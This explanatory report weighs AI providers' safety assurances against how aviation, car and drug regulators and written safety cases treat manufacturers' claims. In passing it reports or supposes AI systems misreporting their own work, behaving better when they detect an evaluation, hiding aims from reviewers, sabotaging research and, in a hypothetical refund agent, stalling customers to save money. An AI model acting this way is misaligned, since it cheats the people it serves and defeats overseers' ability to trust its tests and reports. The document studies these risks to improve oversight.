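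The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI is careful in general. Its agents had already attacked Hugging Face, and some of its training was on hold. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI. A less scrupulous company might also have avoided announcing a deceptive model that week. OpenAI is keeping the underlying model for further training, so it gave up time and some sales, but not the whole investment.

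One model's failure showed outsiders that OpenAI's alignment tests can stop a launch. A test that every model passes is no better evidence of safety than a statement that every provider makes, so this failure makes GPT-6 Astra's release slightly better evidence that it met some standard. How much better depends on the share of unsafe models that would pass. OpenAI has good reason to hope that this share is low, but it may have no good way to measure it.

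Not every alarming statement is against the speaker's interest. In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It also paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, which was a real sacrifice. But by issuing the warning, OpenAI told customers and investors that it had built something exceptionally powerful, whereas admitting that a model misreports its own work has no such advertising value.

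### What an outside reviewer can check

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models, chiefly Claude Opus 4, would sabotage people's work or oversight in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. It had an outside reviewer, METR, examine the report, and METR agreed with that overall conclusion.

A reviewer in METR's position can check whether the conclusion follows from the facts in the report and whether the company has overlooked a way for things to go wrong. It can also test the model's behaviour, since Claude Opus 4 was on the market. It has much more difficulty checking the company's premises, such as what went into the training data or how reliably staff would notice a model tampering with code, because it depends largely on records and answers that the company supplies. METR's agreement therefore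 makes it less likely that Anthropic reasoned badly from what it knew. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic had the facts right, and it cannot rule out that a model hid its aims from both organisations.

OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra also vary in how easily outsiders can check them. In its safety overview, OpenAI says the model is much more resistant than its predecessor to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. OpenAI bases this partly on outside testing, and people outside the company can check it by trying to jailbreak the model. The overview also says that OpenAI monitors every internal run and that its alignment test would block internal use of a model that failed, but outsiders cannot verify either claim by talking to Astra.

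The claim that Astra is OpenAI's "most aligned" model is the hardest to check because it is so broad. eWeek traces it to OpenAI's own evaluations, in which Astra was more likely than its predecessor to respect security restrictions and stay within its authorised scope. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) warns in a policy brief against drawing such general conclusions from narrow results, such as concluding that a model reasons like an expert mathematician because it solves olympiad problems. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, had four business days with Astra, but it specialises in biological capabilities, and a good result there is very little evidence that an agent will respect the limits of its task.

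The 95% and 20% in the reviewer example at the start are also invented, and nobody has reliable figures for real reviewers of alignment claims. Researchers could estimate them by planting faults in some models and counting how many a reviewer finds, although planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

A good reviewer's endorsement is also weaker evidence of safety if the provider can choose which verdicts to publish. Suppose a provider hires three independent reviewers, each of whom would endorse 20% of unsafe systems, and publishes only a favourable report. An unsafe system has about a 49% chance of getting at least one endorsement, and a safe one is almost certain to get one. A reader who knows this and starts at even odds that the system is safe should be about 67% confident after seeing an endorsement, compared with 83% if the provider had hired one reviewer and had to publish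 the verdict either way. Before giving an endorsement much weight, an assessor should therefore ask who chose the reviewer, how many others the provider approached, and whether it had agreed in advance to publish an unfavourable verdict.

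## How do aviation, car and drug regulators treat manufacturers' assurances?

Outside reviewers of an AI model usually work at the provider's invitation and from its records. Regulators of aircraft, cars and drugs also get most of their information from manufacturers, but they have had decades to work out which assurances to accept and on what evidence. They have reached quite different answers. An aircraft maker's employees do much of the checking for the regulator, an American car maker certifies the safety of its own cars, and a drug maker must prove its claims in trials before selling the drug.

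### Who certifies an airliner?

View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* describes the main approvals an American aircraft manufacturer needs from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A type certificate confirms that a design complies with the regulations, and a production certificate confirms that the factory can keep building to that design. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate. To get a type certificate, the manufacturer asserts that the design meets each applicable rule and supports this with analyses, simulator sessions and flight tests.

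The FAA delegates much of the checking to a unit inside the manufacturer. Boeing employs the people in its unit, but they act for the FAA when they approve a design or a test. The FAA delegates mainly because it is short of staff. It has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, who also know the aircraft better.

After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities to review how it had approved the aircraft's flight controls. Their panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, noted in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that most aviation authorities delegate. It concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged, but the FAA had not been engaged enough on the MAX.

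### What the FAA did not know about MCAS

In March 2017, the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of a jet it had first certified in 1967. One MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, false readings from a sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. In the first crash, the software activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it.

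Boeing had told the FAA that MCAS existed, but how it described the software is disputed. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reproduces the minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting. Employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, a system the 737 already had, while still calling it MCAS internally. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA approved the plan.

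Boeing replied that its staff had repeatedly identified MCAS to regulators by name and called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden the software, and that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. Describing it as part of that system was therefore accurate, but made a powerful new function sound like a minor change to an old one. FAA engineers had many other systems to review and gave MCAS little attention.

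The description also became outdated. MCAS was originally meant to activate only at high speed, in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports that Boeing extended it to lower speeds in 2016 and gave it more power to push the nose down, but did not submit documents detailing the change to the FAA. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. The Columbian reports that one of those engineers did not know about the extra power when he recommended letting Boeing oversee the system's safety assessment.

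On the morning Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the pilot did.

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and he found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in internal documents but never told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to.

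The safety analysis assumed that a pilot would react correctly within four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would move just over one degree in that time, which a pilot should be able to correct. But the international panel found no studies supporting the FAA guidance behind the four seconds, and cited research in which pilots took much longer. The assumption came from instructions for test pilots, who know which fault is coming.

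MCAS also relied on a single sensor. AIN (2020), an aviation news service, explains that Boeing's engineers designed it this way because their safety analysis had not rated the risk as catastrophic. In June 2016 an adviser in the delegated unit asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it did not in either crash. The colleague may well have believed this, so even an honest unit could have passed the false assurance to the FAA.

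### What the reviews found

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in the process had led to a significant misunderstanding of the MCAS software. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that the structure of the Boeing unit that did certification work on the FAA's behalf did not ensure its members were sufficiently independent.

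By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing's unit. It initially kept the approval of two safety analyses related to MCAS, but delegated these too in the final months. According to the House committee, the FAA rejected a version of one analysis in January 2017 because it needed corrections, and at the same time let the unit approve the corrected version.

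The rules for modified aircraft contributed to the failure because they require a manufacturer to assess only what it has changed and what the change affects. The sensor that gave MCAS false readings was the same as on earlier 737s, and MCAS did not affect how it worked, so the review did not have to examine how the old sensor might affect the new software. The international panel recommended that reviewers start from the whole aircraft, including its crew. The panel believes that if FAA staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a separate analysis and discovered that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise the nose.

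The House committee could not easily tell whether Boeing had meant to deceive anyone or had shown poor judgement, but observed that the result was the same. Boeing's intent made no difference to the decision to ground the aircraft, but it mattered to prosecutors. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines and victims' families. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud the following year.

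### What changed after the crashes

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors. In its review of the redesign, the FAA (2021) treated the original system's reliance on one sensor and its repeated commands as separate safety issues. The MAX returned to service in November 2020.

A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. This includes the design, intended functions and failure modes of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a crew command. Under this rule Boeing would still tell the FAA what MCAS was for, but would also have to explain how it could fail.

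The law also increased the penalties for putting pressure on delegated staff. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* describes a $1.21 million settlement, a small sum for a company of Boeing's size, over two cases in which the FAA alleged such pressure. Enforcement also depends on the regulator's willingness to act. DeFazio and Larsen, the two congressmen who led the House inquiry, later asked the inspector general to review why the FAA had not acted in another case. Boeing had discovered that a sensor warning did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft, but it kept building them that way and, the congressmen wrote, concealed the fault for over a year.

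In 2019 the FAA took back from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it began returning the job by having Boeing and FAA inspectors issue certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months the FAA (2026) reported that the two groups had made comparable findings about production quality, and it restored Boeing's full authority from 20 July 2026.

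This comparison is better evidence than Boeing's assurance that its inspectors are reliable, although Boeing knew about it and had a strong reason to be careful. It also covers only whether finished aircraft match the approved design. Even a flawless inspection of the two MAX aircraft that crashed would not have revealed the problem with MCAS, because the dangerous software was part of the approved design.

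### Cars that recognised the test

American car makers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards. The maker attaches a label to each car saying it complies, and needs no government approval of the design before selling the car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration later buys and tests some cars, and can order a recall. A maker breaks the law if it certifies a car when, using reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading.

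Car safety regulation depends on standards that anyone with the right equipment can check. One standard sets numerical limits on the forces that crash-test dummies may experience when a car hits a barrier at a set speed. If a manufacturer lies about the result, a government laboratory can buy the same model and repeat the test.

In the European Union, a national authority must approve each type of car before anyone can sell it. The authority relies on tests that a designated technical service carries out or witnesses. The maker then issues a certificate with every car stating that the car matches the approved type. The maker pays for the tests and can choose which country's authority to apply to, so prior approval does not remove commercial pressure.

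Volkswagen's diesel cars had official approval in both the United States and Europe, though the company's emissions fraud is sometimes taken as a failure of self-certification. For emissions, unlike crash safety, American law requires a maker to obtain a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling a car. The agency bases its decision largely on the maker's own test results.

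In the laboratory test, the car drives on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which barely moves on rollers, and then turned the emission controls up. On the road, it let the car emit far more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

Gregory Thompson and colleagues at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy in 2014, in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit. They fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads. The American limit was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times that amount, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in a California state laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit except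 on hilly rural routes, so the switch from laboratory to road could not alone explain the Volkswagens' excess emissions.

Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that made little difference. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after the EPA and California's regulator made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three crimes and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of what it was spending to buy back or repair the cars.

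The Volkswagen case supports both sides of the dispute over behavioural evidence. A fixed test gave wrong results for years because the cars' software could recognise it. A less predictable test, conducted on the road, exposed the problem because the software could not tell it from ordinary driving. This required no access to the company's intentions or code. But the road test could not show why emissions were high, and regulators took more than a year after the measurements to get a confession.

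### Does a defeat device require a bad motive?

American emissions rules define a defeat device as an element of a car's design that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and makes the emission controls less effective in normal driving. Exceptions include cases where the official test substantially includes those conditions, or where the device is necessary to protect the car from damage or an accident. The EU's definition is very similar.

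Both definitions of a defeat device depend on design and effect, not on the maker's motive. An engineer who reduces the emission controls in cold weather only to keep an engine clean may have created a defeat device, even if he never thought about the official test. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that preventing an engine from ageing or clogging up does not qualify for the exception to the ban on these devices. Motive matters for punishment. Volkswagen's guilty plea, for example, included conspiracy to defraud the United States. American law also makes it illegal to sell a part whose main effect is to defeat emission controls if the seller knows, or should know, that people will use it that way.

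A similar rule for AI could apply to a model that behaves better when it detects an evaluation. The regulator would need to show that safeguards weakened in normal use, but not that anyone at the company had planned it. The wording would have to change, though. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the switch into the software, whereas a language model may learn during training to recognise tests, so the regulator might find no separate "element of design".

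### Proving what the label claims

Since 1938 American drug makers have had to show the FDA that a new drug is safe before selling it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress also required them to prove that a drug works. They must provide "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical trials, that the drug will have the effect claimed in its labelling when used under the conditions described there.

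A drug's label determines what its maker has to prove. To sell a pill for lowering blood pressure in adults, a company must show in trials that the pill does this. The trials usually compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who take a placebo or another treatment, often without patients or doctors knowing who received which. In deciding whether to approve the drug, the FDA gives no weight to the company's belief that it works, however sincere, and also refuses to rely on isolated case reports or doctors' general impressions.

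The new rule also applied to drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 the agency had found 1,051 of about 3,400 such products ineffective. Many of the makers had presumably believed their drugs worked, and doctors had prescribed them for years.

The FDA receives detailed trial data as well as the company's summary, checks the analysis and can inspect the hospitals where the trials took place. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues showed how much this access matters by comparing the FDA's records of 74 antidepressant trials with the versions published in journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials (51%) positive. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that suggested a positive result. Among the published trials, 94% were presented as positive.

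If a company makes claims beyond the approved label, the FDA can treat the drug as misbranded. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $3 billion in a settlement over conduct that included promoting the antidepressant Paxil for children, a use the FDA had not approved.

People can infer too much even from a true label. In the 1980s the FDA approved encainide and flecainide for suppressing certain irregular heartbeats, which they did. Doctors also prescribed them to people who had survived heart attacks, expecting that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths. In a trial that tested this over an average of about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. AI evaluators could make the same mistake by treating a good score on an honesty test as proof that a model is safe to put in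 charge of a company's accounts.

Demanding proof can also harm patients by delaying good drugs or keeping them off the market. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that patients lost more from missing treatments than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Other researchers attributed much of the decline to different causes. But deaths among patients waiting for a good drug are harder to notice than deaths caused by a bad one, and a regulator that required similar proof for AI would face the same problem.

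### Why AI is harder to certify

Regulators in these industries came to be able to use manufacturers' assurances partly because the products are stable. A pill from next year's batch should contain the same molecule as the ones in the trial, and an airline cannot redesign its aircraft's flight controls overnight. The MAX shows that approving a modified product by reviewing only the modifications can be very risky. AI providers modify their products much more often, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and a deployer can change a model's behaviour again with new instructions or tools.

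These regulators can also rely on agreed test methods. Two competent laboratories measuring nitrogen oxides from the same car on the same driving pattern should get similar results. By contrast, the AI judges that checked OpenAI's models against the company's specification agreed with each other only moderately. Alignment has no accepted unit of measurement. A claim such as "our most aligned model" would be useless on a drug label because it does not identify a use, a group of users or a measurable effect.

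Aviation, car and drug regulators also have legal powers. The FAA can ground an aircraft, the FDA can examine trial records, and the EPA got Volkswagen to confess by withholding approval the company needed. Outside evaluators of AI mostly get the access providers choose to give them. The EU is a partial exception, because its AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. But access is of limited use without enough people who know what to look for. The FAA had legal access to Boeing, and the agency's engineers still missed the most dangerous feature of MCAS.

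An AI regulator would probably have an even greater shortage of experts than the FAA, and would be tempted to delegate checks to the providers' own staff. If it did, the MAX case suggests that those staff would need to be able to contact the regulator without fear of punishment, and that the regulator would have to keep enough expertise to question their work. The regulator should also not delegate any check on a system whose failure could be catastrophic, even when the provider describes the system as a small addition to an old one.

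### Can AI borrow the arrangement before the science?

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies can already adopt much of aviation's approach. Aviation's software standards require developers to keep records throughout a program's life and to trace each requirement to the finished code, so that authorities can audit the work. The paper also argues that this approach has helped innovation by making liability more predictable. Even without a theory of alignment, a company can record which tests it ran, who approved a release and which warnings it overruled.

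People disagree about how far AI safety can borrow from other industries. Some think the control structures of safety-critical industries can be applied to AI with minor adjustments. Others have found that hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices reveal problems in machine learning, but need continuous monitoring after release to remain workable. Kierans and colleagues favour choosing different tools for different kinds of harm, which seems the most sensible position because a car's barrier test and a drug trial have little in common.

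History partly supports their side. The United States began certifying aircraft in the 1920s, when engineers understood much less about why aircraft failed than they do now. Congress required "adequate and well-controlled" drug trials in 1962, and the FDA set out detailed criteria for them only in 1970. In both industries, the legal requirement gave companies a reason to develop better methods.

But aviation, car and drug regulators could at least see whether an aircraft crashed or a patient recovered. AI regulators could also see some failures, such as a chatbot recommending the wrong insulin dose, and could apply the drug rule to claims about them fairly soon. They could not see a hidden aim that a model never reveals in tests. A regulator that strictly applied the drug rule to claims that a model has no such aim would have to refuse approval to every advanced model, because no provider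 could prove the claim. If it issued certificates without that proof, buyers might trust them as they trust an aircraft's.

Records alone are not enough. Boeing produced many documents about the MAX, but the international panel found the material on MCAS so fragmented that it was difficult to assess whether the system complied. The disclosure duty that Congress added after the crashes may be the most useful rule for AI regulators to borrow now. Under a similar duty, an AI provider would have to tell the regulator what each autonomous function is for, how it can fail, and when a change has made an earlier description out of date. It would also have to hand over alarming internal results, like those from Boeing's 2012 simulator session, without being asked.

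## Can a written safety case turn an assurance into evidence?

A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The AI provider has to make that argument. Without it, a regulator who received all of the provider's alarming test results would still have to work out whether the system was safe.

A written safety case splits a broad assurance, such as "our agent is safe", into narrower claims, so a reviewer can see which ones the provider has tested and which depend on its word. The method has failed badly when the people using it had already made up their minds.

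### A safety case for a refund agent

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence, and scope. The objectives are the conditions that must be true for the system to be safe enough. The arguments connect these objectives to the evidence, and the scope defines where the case holds. Engineers usually state the main objective as a top claim, then divide it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test or record to support directly.

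Suppose an online shoe shop wants to buy an AI agent that answers complaints and issues refunds. The top claim in the safety case might be that the agent is safe enough to issue refunds of up to €100 without human approval, in this shop, for the next six months. The shop has to define "safe enough". It might accept wrong payments of up to €500 on an average day and never more than €5,000, provided the agent rarely refuses customers who are owed money.

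| Claim | Evidence | What could still make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot pay more than €100 per order or €5,000 a day | Inspection of the payment software, which enforces both limits, and attempts to get round them | Someone raises the limits, or the agent can also issue vouchers |
| It rarely pays refunds that are not due | 3,000 varied test requests, none paid | Fraudsters are more inventive than the testers |
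| It rarely withholds refunds that are due | Tests with valid requests, and staff checks on real refusals | Customers give up before the agent refuses |
| Its designers built it to apply the shop's policy, not to save money | Design documents, training records and the system prompt | The model learned something its designers did not intend |
| The shop is running the version that the provider tested | Version records and notices of changes | The provider updates the model without telling the shop |

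By the 3/n rule, 3,000 tests without a failure suggest that no more than about one undeserved request in 1,000 would succeed. If the shop received 2,000 undeserved requests a day, that would mean at most about two wrong payments a day, costing up to €200 in total. The estimate fails if a fraudster finds a wording that always works, but the payment software would still stop her at €5,000. That limit strengthens the safety case, which would otherwise rely on the model alone.

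### Where the designers' intent comes in

The fourth claim concerns how the provider built the agent. A reviewer might want it because tests with valid requests could miss some ways of withholding a refund. For example, an agent that had learned to save money might never refuse anyone, but could keep asking for one more photograph of the shoes until the customer lost patience.

The provider might reply, "We trained it to apply your policy, not to save you money." This reply combines three premises, and each needs different evidence.

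One claim is that the designers wanted the agent to apply the policy. Dated design documents can support this claim, especially if the designers wrote them before anyone asked about stalling.

The sentence also implies that the designers trained and instructed the agent accordingly. The reviewer would need to see what the training rewarded and which system prompt the shop is running. If the agent earned a point for every conversation that ended without a refund, the designers could be sincere about the policy and still have trained it to stall.

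Finally, the agent has to have learned what its developers meant to teach it. The reviewer would need tests in which stalling saves money, and records of how often real customers give up, because design documents can't show what the agent learned.

The provider's sincerity therefore supports only the premise about what the designers wanted, and that premise does the least to protect a customer. The training records are more useful, because if they show a reward for avoiding refunds, the reviewer knows what to test for. If they show no such reward, she has somewhat more reason to expect the system to behave well in untested conversations.

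The provider's stated intent also limits what the safety case covers. The provider declared that the agent was for refunds of up to €100, so the case doesn't cover refunds on €900 laptops, even if the same agent handles them.

Long arguments can look more secure than they are. If a conclusion needs ten independent premises and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, she should be only about 60% sure that all ten are true. Real premises are rarely independent, and the percentages are usually guesses. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed method of calculating such confidence would be trustworthy in practice. The arithmetic is still a good reason not to add unchecked premises.

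### Piper Alpha and the operator's duty

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases in the United Kingdom to 1965, in the nuclear industry. The method became much better known after a disaster at sea.

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, operated by Occidental. On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers started a pump without knowing that a maintenance team had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped where the valve had been and exploded. The platform's internal walls could resist fire but not a blast, and the fire spread until it burst large pipelines carrying gas from other platforms. The disaster killed 167 people.

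Workers should have learned about the valve from Occidental's written work permits. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that managers had assumed the permit system worked because nobody had reported problems. A government inspector had visited in June and also missed the failings.

In his 1990 report, Cullen recommended that every operator be required to make the case for the safety of its own installation. Earlier rules had largely prescribed equipment and procedures, and a company could follow them without asking what an explosion would do to its own platform. Regulations in 1992 required operators to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, show how they controlled those hazards, and submit the case to the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. An operator could not run an installation unless the regulator had accepted its case.

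British nuclear operators have a similar duty under their site licences, which require safety cases for each stage of a plant's life, from design to dismantling. The Office for Nuclear Regulation can withhold permission for a major step, such as starting a reactor, until it is satisfied. The safety case also sets limits that staff must obey, for example on temperature. Operators must update it when they modify the plant and review it periodically, typically every ten years. An AI provider under the same duty would have to update its safety case before releasing a new version of its model.

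### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

The Nimrod was a patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force (RAF) had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006 one of them, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to find out why.

Fuel had come into contact with a hot pipe. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports the review's conclusion that design flaws from 1969, 1979 and 1989 all played a crucial part. The first two put hot-air pipes close to fuel, and the third came with permanent in-flight refuelling equipment, which could make a tank overflow.

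The year before the fire, the Ministry of Defence finished a safety case for the Nimrod that should have found this danger. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) records that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with the ministry's project team, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

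Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. A widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years, undermined the work.

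Thirty years of flying is real evidence of safety, but a good record cannot rule out a rare fault, and this record was less clean than people assumed, since earlier incidents had been warnings. Because people assumed the aircraft was already safe, they saw their job as documenting its safety and treated unresolved hazards as unfinished paperwork.

BAE Systems left over 40% of its listed hazards "open" and over 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that it still gave the ministry the impression that the task was complete. QinetiQ supported the case without properly reading BAE's reports. A minister who asked about the Nimrod in 2005 could have learned that its manufacturer had prepared a safety case, an independent adviser had supported it and the project team had accepted it. These facts provided almost no evidence that the aircraft would not catch fire.

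In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) blamed a culture of "paper safety" and listed other faults, including obscure language, routine outsourcing and too little input from the people who operated the aircraft. His review had proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". According to his December 2009 statement, the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. Cullen had earlier given a similar warning in his inquiry into a rail crash. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes him as saying that safety cases were meant as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

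### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, thinks the problem is the safety case method itself as well as careless use of it. Her best-known critique is *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016), first circulated in 2011. Because of confirmation bias, people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson wants engineers to assume instead that the system is unsafe and look for ways it could cause harm.

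The bias can also affect the regulator. Someone who receives a 500-page argument will tend to check whether its steps follow, and may never think of a hazard it leaves out. A reviewer of the refund agent could spend a week on the payment limits without wondering whether the agent reveals one customer's address to another, a hazard the table above also omits.

Defenders of safety cases concede part of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they find the risk of confirmation bias credible. They add that nobody has established whether most safety activities of any kind are effective and worth their cost. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, citing research indicating that it is extremely difficult or even impossible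 to produce a safety case free of the bias.

Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, was less convinced. In 2014 he asked on the System Safety Mailing List why, if the bias was such a big problem, it did not badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf. The question was fair then, but the 737 MAX has since weakened the argument behind it.

One remedy is to have someone outside the team try to refute the argument. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, so independence alone is not enough. The challenger also needs time to read the evidence and something to gain, or at least nothing to lose, from finding a fault. For example, the shoe shop could pay a tester a bonus for every undeserved refund she obtains.

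A safety case can also record doubts about its claims, which safety engineers sometimes call "defeaters". For the refund agent, one might be "A customer can obtain a refund by claiming to work for the shop." Whoever writes the case must then answer the doubt with evidence or leave it listed as an unresolved risk. This makes it harder to present a case as finished when 40% of its hazards are unresolved.

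Regulators could also require the provider to search for counter-evidence and to report how it searched as well as what it found. "We found no cases of stalling" is much stronger evidence if three people spent a month trying to make the agent stall than if nobody looked. None of these remedies removes the bias, but they all make a confident, careless case harder to write. I would want all three before giving a safety case much more weight than the provider's assurance.

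### From research sketches to OpenAI's training runs

AI researchers began adapting safety cases to the most advanced AI models before companies adopted the term for their own procedures. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four categories. A developer might argue that its system cannot cause a catastrophe, that other measures would stop it from causing one, that it can be trusted not to cause one even though it could, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe.

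The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it lacks dangerous skills, because tests can show fairly directly whether it has them. Anthropic expected to need other arguments as models improved. In 2024 it published sketches of some of these arguments, which it said were not full safety cases.

Arguments for trusting a capable model depend most on whether its designers' intentions took effect. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The developer would train the agent through debate, in which one AI system points out flaws in another's answers. The argument needs four claims to be true: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it will not become much less honest in use, and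 the company can tolerate some errors. A developer could measure the agent's skill at debate. It is much harder to establish that this skill makes the agent mostly honest, and Buhl and colleagues say this needs further research.

Feakins and colleagues found significant limitations in alignment researchers' work on safety cases. They point to older industries, where a safety case stays in use throughout a system's life.

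OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* appeared on September 28, 2026, the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier run continues in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how difficult it is to be as rigorous as aviation or nuclear power. A developer could therefore meet the immediate requirement with something less than a safety case.

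The documentation would cover how the developer discourages misaligned behaviour during training, how it measures alignment, and how it contains and monitors the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines also call for checking whether models recognise when they are being tested. The guidelines do not cover using the model inside the company or releasing it.

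Some of the guidelines resemble the remedies for confirmation bias. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* summarizes them as including dissents, a list of remaining risks, investigations of misalignment incidents and later public disclosure. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve. Mowshowitz would add the board and ordinary technical staff to the approvers. He thinks the full list would be a large improvement, but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

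Dissents are useful only if staff are willing to write them. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the company's handling of the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly. According to the Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot tell which account is fairer, but remaining staff who believe the letter may soften their dissents even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

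### Who reviews OpenAI's case?

By November OpenAI had gone further and introduced safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The document also states that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI accepts its safety cases itself, without the approval from an outside authority that an offshore operator needs.

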